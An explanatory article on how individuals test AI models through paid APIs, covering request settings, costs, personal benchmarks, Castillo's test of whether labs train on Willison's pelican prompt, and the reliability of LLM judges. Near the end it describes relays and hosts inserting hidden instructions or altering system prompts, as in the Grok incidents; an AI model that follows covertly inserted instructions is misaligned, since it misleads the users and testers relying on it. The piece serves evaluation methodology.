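# Testing AI Models Through Paid APIs: What Individual Users Can and Cannot Establish

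## What paid API testing is and who does it

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell access to them through chat apps and through an API (application programming interface). With an API, the customer's program sends text to a model and receives the answer, and the company charges for the amount of text sent and received. APIs are mainly for developers building models into products, but anyone with a payment card can open an account, and some people use theirs to test the models. They write a set of questions, send them by script, record the answers and often publish a conclusion about what the model can do or how it behaves. These testers include security researchers, professors, hobbyists and programmers choosing a coding assistant.

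### What goes into a call and what comes back

A call is one request and one response. The request goes to an endpoint, the named address at which a provider serves a model. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for calls to Claude, lists three required fields: the model's name, the messages, and a maximum output length. The tester can add a system prompt, which contains instructions that come before the user's text and apply to the whole conversation, such as "answer with a number only". OpenAI's *Create a model response* gives such instructions precedence over those in the user's message. A typical request is short. OpenAI's sample call names GPT-6.2 Astra, sets the reasoning effort to low, and asks for a small script that transposes a matrix.

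Older guides to testing focus on a setting called temperature. A model writes text one token at a time, and a token is often only part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Higher values produce more inventive text and more mistakes, according to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a manual for web programmers. Testers used to set the temperature to zero so that a repeated question would get nearly the same answer.

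Providers have mostly withdrawn this control from their newest models. Customers must leave temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to leave out both temperature and log probabilities (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token) unless the reasoning effort is "none", a level GPT-6 Astra doesn't have. Nette warns that Gemini accepts a temperature but ignores it. This is worse for a tester than an error message, because the response doesn't show that the setting had no effect.

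The main control left is reasoning effort. Current models work through a problem in text that the customer mostly does not see, and the effort setting influences how long they do this before answering. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so the same level can produce very different amounts of work on different questions. The default is high on most Claude models but medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so someone who compares two models without setting the effort may also be comparing two effort levels.

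Setting the output limit too low is a common way to spoil a test, because hidden reasoning counts toward the limit. A call can reach it before the model produces any visible answer, and OpenAI points out that the customer still pays. A script would score that blank as a wrong answer unless it checks whether the response has the status "incomplete". OpenAI recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

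The API returns the text, the name of the model, the reason it stopped, and a count of input and output tokens. The smallest example in Anthropic's *Messages examples* is a reply of "Hello!", with 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that exchange would cost about three hundredths of a cent. Customers also pay for the tokens a model uses for reasoning. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, on OpenAI's community forum, gives an example in which a model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for its answer, and the customer pays for roughly 3,300. At the price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $50 per million output tokens, that is 16.5 cents, including 15 cents for reasoning the customer never reads.

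A chat app makes calls of this kind for the user. The company writes the system prompt, picks most of the settings and keeps the conversation, and it may add notes from earlier chats or web search results. A tester who uses the API makes these choices instead. Anthropic's API is also stateless by default, so the server carries nothing over from one call to the next, and the program resends the whole conversation each time. The tester can therefore ask each question with no earlier conversation attached. The tester can also invent the model's earlier turns, because Anthropic does not require that they came from Claude.

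Scripts also make repeated testing easier. With one line changed, a script can put the same hundred questions to a new model, hold the settings fixed, and ask each question fifty times overnight, which would be tedious to do by hand in a chat window. The risk of an unexpectedly large bill has also fallen. Since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers can set a monthly spending cap at which the API starts to reject their requests.

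### Capability, propensity and two kinds of test

These tests try to measure capabilities or propensities, and people often confuse the two in published claims. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt and settings. For example, if a model is asked to write a C program that draws the American flag, and the program compiles and draws it, the model has that capability. A propensity is something a model tends to do under ordinary or specified conditions, such as praising a weak business plan.

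Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, pitched several AIs a company that would deliver guacamole by drone and asked each to rate the idea ten times. He describes the test in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, and says he would have rated the idea 2 out of 10 or lower. Each AI's ratings were fairly consistent, but Grok and Microsoft Copilot were enthusiastic while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. Mollick worries that an AI adviser that rates every idea three or four points too high would push thousands of decisions the same way. Copilot is a product built around a model, though, so its enthusiasm could come as much from Microsoft's instructions as from the model. Testing through an API with a system prompt the tester chooses removes some of that doubt.

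The drone question is an informal test, meaning a small test that an individual user designs, pays for and interprets without an agreed protocol. Other examples are Mollick's request to every new image model for an otter on a plane and the programmer Simon Willison's request for a pelican on a bicycle. A formal capability evaluation is a documented measurement by a laboratory, institute or research group. It includes a defined set of tasks, rules for scoring and reporting, and an account of elicitation, which is the work of finding the prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's GDPval is an example. According to One Useful Thing, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did each task, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI, spending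 over an hour on each question.

### From shared transcripts to personal benchmarks

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users through an API in June 2020, at first by invitation. People were soon posting transcripts of what it could and could not do, and arguing over whether the model or the prompt caused its failures. Transcripts are hard to rerun on the next model. A personal benchmark suite makes this easier by storing the questions with code that checks the answers.

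The best-known suite is by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who released it in February 2024. He drew nearly 100 tests from his own past conversations with language models, so they reflect what one working programmer wanted help with. Willison's *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark* highlights a test that asks the model for a C program that draws the US flag. The script compiles the program and runs it in a container isolated from the rest of the computer. It then gives the picture to a second model that can read images, asks what flag is shown, and looks for "United States" or "USA" in the reply. No person has to judge the result, but a mistake by the image reader counts against the model under test.

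In April 2025, Edward Yang, blogging as ezyang, argued in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* that ordinary programmers should keep their own sets of tests. Yang objected that popular coding benchmarks draw on programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are a small part of what people ask for. He works as usual and considers saving any task that a leading model fails. In one saved task, the model is given the source code of a tool that makes animated images and must write a program that turns a recording of a terminal session into frames of plain text. The first attempt got the timing of the frames slightly wrong. Adding a sentence to the prompt on how the original tool grouped its frames fixed the problem, but Yang thought a good model should not need the hint, so he saved the version without it. Rerunning the suite on a new model costs "a few bucks".

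Building a test suite from prompts that one model failed is a sensible way to decide which model to use next month, but a worse way to rank models in public. That model starts with a score near zero, while the other models are tested on questions that weren't chosen for being hard for them. Some of the failures will also be due to random variation in the model's output, and Yang reruns failed prompts partly to see whether a second attempt passes.

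Most of Yang's real work is changing existing projects, which does not fit into a single question. One solution is to save the state of the whole project and have a new model work on it. A cheaper one is to save the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong and resend it, which a stateless API allows. Yang acknowledges that another model would have produced a different conversation and might never have reached that point.

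### How common informal testing is, and how much the tester matters

The most complete study of how users test models themselves is *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It uses the users' own word for this, "vibe-testing", and covers chat apps as well as APIs. The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 82% had tested models with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

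These figures describe enthusiasts. Only 6% of the respondents were non-technical, 92% used AI tools every day, and people who answer an unpaid survey about testing models presumably test models themselves. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show how many users in general test models, let alone how many do so through a paid API. The 86% figure is based on respondents' impressions and doesn't show whether the impression or the benchmark was more accurate.

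Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a subjective judgment. Two language models extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They identified seven ways testers vary the question, such as how much context it gives, how tight its constraints are and how much it leaves vague. They also identified eleven aspects of the answer that testers judge, from correctness to whether the model seems human. The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, and their search terms included "feels" and "vibes", so the collection shows the range of tests people run but not which kinds are typical.

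In the third part, Itzhak and colleagues examined whether the tester's identity can change the result. They wrote four user profiles: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 then rewrote 100 short programming problems from MBPP+, a standard benchmark, in each user's voice, with that user's circumstances and preferences. As a control, they made neutral rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user. Pairs of models answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's own tests, it won. Otherwise LLM judges, language models that score other models' answers, decided which answer that user would prefer. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to offset any bias toward the first answer.

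The sharpest reversal came when GPT-5.1 met GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The figures are GPT-5.1's share of wins.

| User profile | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite (control) | Prompt tailored to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

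With the original prompts, a simulated beginner preferred the smaller model to GPT-5.1 almost every time. With tailored prompts, GPT-5.1 won about three times in four, and the control rules out rewording alone as the cause. Tailoring also raised GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner against the older GPT-4o from 0.09 to 0.94. It made no difference between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, where the beginner's result stayed at 0.54 throughout.

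The researchers' reading of the answers suggests that this happened because GPT-5.1 tends to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length, like a tutor. In the original condition, only the judge was told that the user was a beginner, and it preferred the longer explanations. When the prompt also included this information, GPT-5.1 adapted. The 0.03 is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.1 can help a beginner. It measures how the model does when someone asks a bare question and judges the answer by standards they didn't state, as informal testers often do.

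The size of the shift depends on which models do the rewriting and judging. When Qwen3-32B did the rewriting and GPT-5.1 was removed as a judge, the beginner's figure rose from 0.04 to only 0.40, a big change but not a reversal. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the shift was smaller because GPT-5.1 was no longer judging. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the figure still reached 0.72 in another check where Qwen3-14B was the only judge of GPT-5.1's rewrites. The choice of rewriter may also matter, or GPT-OSS-20B may have favoured its own answers when judging.

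No real beginners took part in these comparisons. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 of the judges' decisions, and they agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight of the 32 decisions involved tailored prompts. Agreement on those was low, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Because the reversal depends on the tailored prompts, it may partly reflect the judging models' preferences. The tasks were also narrow. Each was a single coding question with no follow-up, and its answer could be tested automatically for correctness, whereas much informal testing involves work that has no such test.

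## One small test from start to finish: design, cost and scoring

In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison gave 16 models the same prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file is text that lists shapes, positions and colours, which a browser turns into a picture. A model that only writes text can therefore draw, but it has to work out where everything goes without seeing the result. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) says he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed yet for companies to have trained on.

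He has since run the prompt on almost every major release, and the drawings became famous enough that readers kept asking whether AI labs train their models on the prompt. In July 2026 Dylan Castillo spent about $80 trying to find out. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) provides the code, the drawings and a list of the experiment's weaknesses, so anyone can follow the test from the first prompt to the conclusion.

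### What Willison claims for the pelican

Willison has always called the test a joke about how hard it is to compare models, yet better pelicans did tend to come from more useful models. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) reports that this pattern stopped holding in April 2026. A compressed 21 GB version of an Alibaba model, running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful.

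By July, Willison was telling readers not to compare models by their pelican drawings (*Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, 2026). He still runs the prompt to confirm that a model can produce valid SVG, to get a rough idea of what a simple task costs, and to compare releases within one model family. The drawing doesn't test the ability he considers most important in current models, operating tools reliably over a long conversation.

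In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) responds to the suspicion that labs train for his test mainly by arguing that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and notably worse drawings would reveal the training. He added that the pelicans of late 2025 still looked awful, so any such training was going badly, and that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

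The argument depends on a proper check, and the early checks were single drawings. After the Alibaba model's win, Willison tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and preferred the Alibaba model again. Topfi, a Hacker News commenter, asked the same model for a sloth on a skateboard and got a barely recognisable drawing. One drawing of each isn't enough to settle the question, because a model's drawings vary from run to run and a sloth may be harder to draw than a flamingo.

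### Castillo's grid

Castillo paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). This gave 48 prompts with almost the same wording as Willison's. Flamingos and herons resemble pelicans, cats are easy to draw, and whales are very unlike pelicans. If a lab had trained on Willison's prompt, its model should draw pelicans, bicycles or that exact combination better than it draws the rest of the grid.

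He sent every prompt three times to each of seven models. Three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra). That makes 8 × 6 × 3 × 7 = 1,008 drawings, or 144 per model. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a relay to many companies' models, with the temperature at 1.0 and the same reasoning effort requested from each. Differences in settings between models matter less here than in a ranking, because the test mainly compares each lab's pelicans with the same lab's drawings of other animals, such as cats and whales.

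A script converted each SVG into an image. When a model returned no SVG, or one that would not render, the script repeated the request until it got a valid drawing. Discarding failures inflates the score of a model that often fails, but Castillo needed only 11 retries in the whole experiment. A test with many more failures would have to count them in the score.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated the images one at a time, scoring the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. Castillo averaged the three ratings into a judge score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite separately recorded which animal and vehicle it recognised, which way the subject faced, and what else was in the scene.

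The word "plane" was a mistake because models often interpreted it as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on one. Gemini found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings and found one in all the remaining drawings. Castillo says the budget limited how much he could revise the prompts, but a trial run of one drawing per animal on one model would have cost well under a dollar and might have exposed the problem.

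### Separating difficulty from special training

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. This is only weak evidence against the theory that labs train on that drawing, because the ranking also reflects how hard each combination is to draw. A bicycle needs matching wheels, a frame that reaches both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge noted a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle drawings. A lab could train a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the model could still draw a cat on a skateboard better.

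Castillo dealt with this by fitting a regression, which treats each drawing's score as a sum of parts:

*score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of this animal on this vehicle + the lab's pelican effect + the lab's bicycle effect + the lab's extra effect for a pelican on a bicycle + random variation*

The pelican effect applies only to drawings with pelicans, the bicycle effect only to drawings with bicycles, and the extra effect only to the drawing Willison asks for, a pelican on a bicycle. The difficulty term is the same for all seven labs. Suppose a lab scores 0.4 points above the average lab on drawings with neither a pelican nor a bicycle, 0.5 above on pelicans with other vehicles, and 0.6 above on other animals on bicycles. Its pelican effect is 0.1 and its bicycle effect is 0.2, so its pelicans on bicycles should score 0.7 above average. If they actually score 1.3 above, the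 remaining 0.6 is the extra effect, an advantage specific to Willison's prompt.

The test produced 21 estimates, three effects for each of seven labs. The pelican effects ran from −0.11 to +0.14 judge points, and none was close to significant. The bicycle effects ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest extra effect was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12. Only Gemini's bicycle effect, with a p-value of 0.022, passed the usual threshold of 0.05. About one in 21 tests would pass that threshold by chance alone, and Gemini's result would not pass the stricter threshold of about 0.002 that corrects for the number of tests.

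Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, and no other combination was unanimous. But 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings face right, and antelopes and pelicans on scooters did so in 20 of 21 cases. If a pelican on a bicycle normally faced right nine times in ten, about one in nine sets of 21 drawings would all face right by chance. The scenery was no more suspicious, since other combinations had recurring details of their own. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun in the picture, and 38% of otters on planes wore scarves.

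### What the result rules out

Castillo says the confidence intervals extend about 0.6 judge points either way on average, and that the test would miss any smaller boost. That figure can't apply to all 21 estimates, because Gemini's +0.27 would not have been significant with an interval that wide. The figure fits the extra effects better, because each depends heavily on just three drawings of a pelican on a bicycle. For GLM-5.2, the reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.1 to +0.8.

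The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage. If a lab's training had raised its score for this drawing by two points on a five-point scale, the difference would have stood out. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of a third of a point, which GLM-5.2 may have.

Another limitation would remain even with more drawings. The regression compares each lab with the average lab, so if all seven had trained on Willison's prompt with equal success, the difficulty term would absorb the boost and a pelican on a bicycle would look easier to draw than it is. Only the raw ranking is evidence against that possibility, and nobody knows where the combination would have ranked without training.

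A lab that trained on SVG drawings in general, or on all kinds of animals on vehicles, would also escape detection. Its scores would rise across the whole grid, and the regression would attribute the rise to the lab's general level. Castillo calls this "SVGmaxxing" and thinks it is the more plausible explanation. Google openly promoted better SVG animation when it announced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Jeff Dean, Google's Gemini lead, posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. By May, Willison (2026) joked in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that perhaps the labs had been paying attention after all.

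A wider set of prompts would narrow this down a little. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes a project in which Tom Gally ran 30 prompts, such as "an octopus operating a pipe organ", on nine models. If a model draws animals on vehicles well but the octopus badly, it has probably been trained to draw animals on vehicles. If it draws everything well, the drawings can't show whether the skill came from deliberate training on SVG or from general improvement.

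Castillo's result also covers only the models he tested. The one that produced the bad sloth, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was not among them.

### What the test cost and what a better one would cost

The cost of a small test is the sum, over the models, of:

*prompts × samples × [input tokens × input price + (visible output tokens + hidden reasoning tokens) × output price] + judge calls × cost per judge call*

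Castillo's $80 comes to about 8 cents per drawing, including the judging. Retries count as extra samples.

The hidden reasoning can cost several times as much as the drawing. When Willison gave his prompt to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it used 95 input tokens, 3,417 tokens for the visible answer and 13,241 for reasoning. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input cost 0.03 cents, the drawing 5 cents and the reasoning 20 cents. At 25 cents a drawing, Castillo's 144 prompts and repeats would cost $36 for that model.

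The effort setting can change the bill even more. Willison's *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* includes a November 2026 comparison in which GPT-6.2 Astra drew the pelican for 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max. At those prices, a grid of 144 drawings would cost about $17 at high effort and $128 at max. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort used 128,000 reasoning tokens, which cost more than $5, and returned no image. Higher effort also doesn't guarantee a better picture. When Willison ran Meta's Muse Ember at six effort levels, quality did not rise consistently with effort, and the model failed to return a complete file at one level.

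Judging drawings in pairs can be very cheap. For the 2025 conference talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison had GPT-4.1 Mini choose the better drawing in each pair and turned the choices into a ranking. The judge calls cost 18 cents in total. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of drawings. Castillo's 21 pelicans on bicycles would make 210 pairs, and all 1,008 drawings would make more than half a million, so rating images one at a time was the practical choice.

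The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving Castillo's intervals from 0.6 to 0.3 points would take about four times as many drawings. That would mean 12 per prompt instead of 3, or 4,032 in all, at a cost of roughly $320.

It would be cheaper to add only pelicans on bicycles, the source of the uncertainty. Nine more from each model, 63 drawings in all, would cost about $5. If scores vary by similar amounts across the grid, that would narrow the interval for the extra effect from about 0.6 to about 0.4. Neither purchase would correct for a judge that rates the drawings badly.

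### Scoring by script or by eye

The simplest way to score an answer is exact match, where a script compares it with a stored answer. This costs nothing and gives the same result every time, but it only works when a question has one right answer in a predictable form. If the stored answer is "12", the script may mark "twelve" wrong. Exact match is useless for scoring a drawing of a pelican, because there are many ways to draw a good one.

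If the answer is a program, a script can run it and check what it does, as Carlini's test suite does with the American flag. Castillo's rendering step is a weak version of this because it only establishes that the file is valid SVG, and even a blank canvas would pass.

A person can judge qualities that a script can't, and looking through 1,008 drawings at ten seconds each takes just under three hours. That person should see the drawings in random order without knowing which model made each one, since someone who expects GLM to cheat will see better pelicans from GLM. Castillo looked through the images before running the analysis, but he knew which model had made each one. Only GLM-5.2's first pelican on a bicycle caught his eye. GLM-5.2 later had the largest extra effect, so his impression matched the judge's results, which is mildly reassuring.

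People often disagree about answers even when they don't know the source. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two natural language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing where they came from and gave the same verdict on only 66.5%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of developers' commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program. Six people rated how well each message captured the change, and all six gave the same score to just 8.5% of the messages. One careful reader's scores are therefore also noisy, and a second reader is useful mainly for estimating how much they vary.

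### How far to trust an LLM judge

The first weakness Castillo lists is the judge. He used only one, did little to align it with his own judgment, and didn't check whether it would give the same scores twice. This matters especially because he found no advantage. If a judge can't distinguish a good bicycle from a mediocre one, every effect in the regression shrinks towards zero, and a lab that had trained on the prompt would look as though it hadn't.

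Judges that can read images agree with people more closely on some tasks than on others. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well image generators follow visual instructions, the best judge's scores matched human ratings almost as well as people matched each other. *SketchVLM* (2026) had judges rate marks that models draw on an image to explain an answer, such as a path through a maze, and the judge did much worse than people. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked for the stronger of two images, and even the people agreed with each other only moderately. The three studies used different statistics, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

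| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIF-Bench* | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| *SketchVLM* | Weighted kappa | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | Kappa | 0.30 (best judge, against the human majority) | 0.30 |

Judges seem weakest at spotting the kind of flaw that spoils a drawing of a bicycle. The judge in *SketchVLM* could miss a path that went through a wall. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a judge's ratings agreed well with people's on whether an image fitted the prompt, but were too lenient on visual defects such as misaligned layouts. The most relevant experiment is in *SVG-Score* (Cipriano, Zini and colleagues, 2026), which took 200 SVG drawings with accurate captions and changed one thing in each caption, such as a colour, a number or a position, so that a good judge should lower its score. A small Qwen model generally did so for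 coloured drawings, but for black-and-white ones its scores hardly changed when numbers or positions were wrong. Castillo's judge is a different model and found faults in two thirds of the bicycles, but nobody has counted the faults it missed.

Headline agreement figures for judges need careful reading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three sets of text comparisons. On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole gap, because with three possible verdicts and one-third agreement by chance, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their 85% leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. Judges struggle with ties.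 In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, most human raters called the images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while most of the judges did so in only 5.

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. *VectorGym* (2026) compared several judges with 17 human raters and chose Gemini 3 Pro for SVGs drawn from a text description but GPT-5.1 for edits to existing SVGs. Using a newer model isn't reliably better either. On software tasks, He and colleagues found no consistent gain over the older judges from three frontier models or two multi-agent methods.

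When a model judges two answers against each other, their order can affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the verdict reversed in 55.4% of cases. Random verdicts would reverse in half of cases, so these judges were partly choosing by position. They were older models, mostly from 2024, in compressed form. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested reversed much less often, with a median rate of about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

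Repeating a question in the same order won't reveal position bias. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. For a ranking built from pairs, like Willison's in 2025, the judge therefore needs to see every pair in both orders. Castillo avoided the problem by showing the judge one image at a time.

Judges may also favour their own company's models, which is hard to measure because a judge's own family may have given the better answer. Awuni and colleagues solved this by comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers, such as a Qwen judge's and other judges' support for Qwen's answers. Judges from all four families gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Judges that can read images show a similar preference for their own output, according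 to *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), though GPT-4o's was relatively low. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

Other studies found no such preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones and found no sign that judges favoured their own families. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. In blind judging, the preference for their own picks disappeared. Much of the bias therefore probably comes from familiar style. This fits the measurements by Awuni and colleagues, in which judges could predict text from their own family much more easily. It's unclear whether the same happens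 with drawings, where the judge sees the picture, not the code.

Castillo's design partly protects against bias in the judge, which comes from the same family as one of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra. If the judge's scores favor Terra's style, they should be inflated as much for Terra's cats as for its pelicans, and the regression will treat the inflation as part of Terra's general level. In an ordinary ranking of the models, it would raise Terra's score.

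Adding a second LLM judge helps less than you might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the LLM judges agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, which was more than the human raters agreed among themselves, but the judges agreed poorly with the human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

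Castillo could learn more by spending an hour scoring 100 of his drawings without seeing the model names. He could then compare his scores with Luna's, and have Luna score the same images three times. He could also replace the 1-to-5 ratings with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame reaches both wheels. Judges agreed with people on about 85% of such questions in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators that combine several reference pictures. The tasks in these studies differ too much to say how much of that agreement is due to the yes-or-no format, but the questions would at least show which parts of the bicycle Luna's answers differ from his on.

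### Choosing what to show, and publishing the test

A good scoring method doesn't make a test reliable if the tester publishes only some of the results. Castillo could have reported only Gemini's bicycle effect, with its p-value of 0.022, under a headline about Google training on bicycles. Every figure in that post would have been correct. Readers can see that the effect looks like chance because he also published the other 20 results.

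Choosing the best drawing has a similar effect. If the quality of a model's drawings follows a bell curve, the best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above that model's mean, and the best of five 1.16. So a model with five attempts will tend to beat an equally good model with one. Willison ran Claude Fable 5.2 at all five effort levels and put "the best result I got" in his post. He also linked to the full set and mentioned the level that failed, but readers who share the picture usually leave out the link.

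The same selection happens across testers. If a hundred people each try a strange prompt and only those who get a striking failure post it, forum readers see only the failures. The barely recognisable sloth may be a sign of narrow training, or it may be the one bad drawing that somebody thought worth sharing. Requesting ten sloths from each of several models would cost a few dollars and help to distinguish between these explanations.

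Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because anything on a public web page can end up in the text that companies collect for training. Willison chose his prompt because the drawings didn't exist yet, and by late November 2026 his own site had 163 posts about them. Tests with fixed answers suffer most, because a model that has seen the answer can repeat it without being able to solve the problem. A drawing has no single answer to memorise, and Willison argues that a model trained on his published collection would learn to draw very weird pelicans. Copying is therefore less of a concern for drawings, but a lab can still train for the test without good examples from the web. It can have a model draw the prompt thousands of times, score the results with another model and train on the best.

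Secret prompts protect against this only until someone publishes them. When Willison published his backup prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, in April 2026, he said he was "burning" it. Three months later, Castillo's grid of 48 prompts included the same combination as part of the comparison for the pelican. One compromised prompt in 48 makes little difference, but all 48 are now public, so a rerun on next year's models will be less informative than the original.

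The simplest remedy is to keep the method and change the nouns. Twenty new animals and twenty new vehicles give 400 combinations, and a tester can pick 48 at random on the day a model comes out. Scores from different months will then be based on different prompts, so the tester also has to run the new prompts on the older models. At Castillo's 8 cents a drawing, three samples of 48 prompts cost about $12 per model.

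## Which model and settings the API is actually serving

Running new prompts on an older model gives a fair comparison only if the model's name still refers to the same system. The tester can't inspect that system, and several pieces of software between the tester's script and the model can change the answer while the name stays the same.

### The path of a request

Castillo sent his requests through a relay, which passes them to the host, the company that runs the model. Miao, Huang and colleagues warn in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) that a relay can override the customer's system prompt or temperature, insert hidden instructions, add a search tool, or edit the answer before returning it. The relay also chooses the host, and one model name can lead to any of several companies. In 2025, OpenRouter offered more than 500 models through 813 endpoints, according to *Log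 Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

The host's own router assigns the request to particular machines. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a host could quietly use a lighter model at busy times, or different variants for different kinds of question. The host can also add instructions that the customer never sees. On three occasions in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received answers from a model with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

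Safety filters are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the request, and sometimes the answer, and can stop the main model from responding.

The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A host can store each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run, but it slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Different chips and software versions also round numbers differently, which is one reason identical requests can get different answers.

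### What a pinned name promises

A version-pinned name fixes only part of this path. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and updated versions get new names. This also applies to names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. The exceptions are short aliases for some older models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the latest dated version. A tester who wants a fixed version should request claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 instead.

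The promise doesn't cover the router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each token. Anthropic says updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior" and are the most likely explanation when behavior changes under a stable model name.

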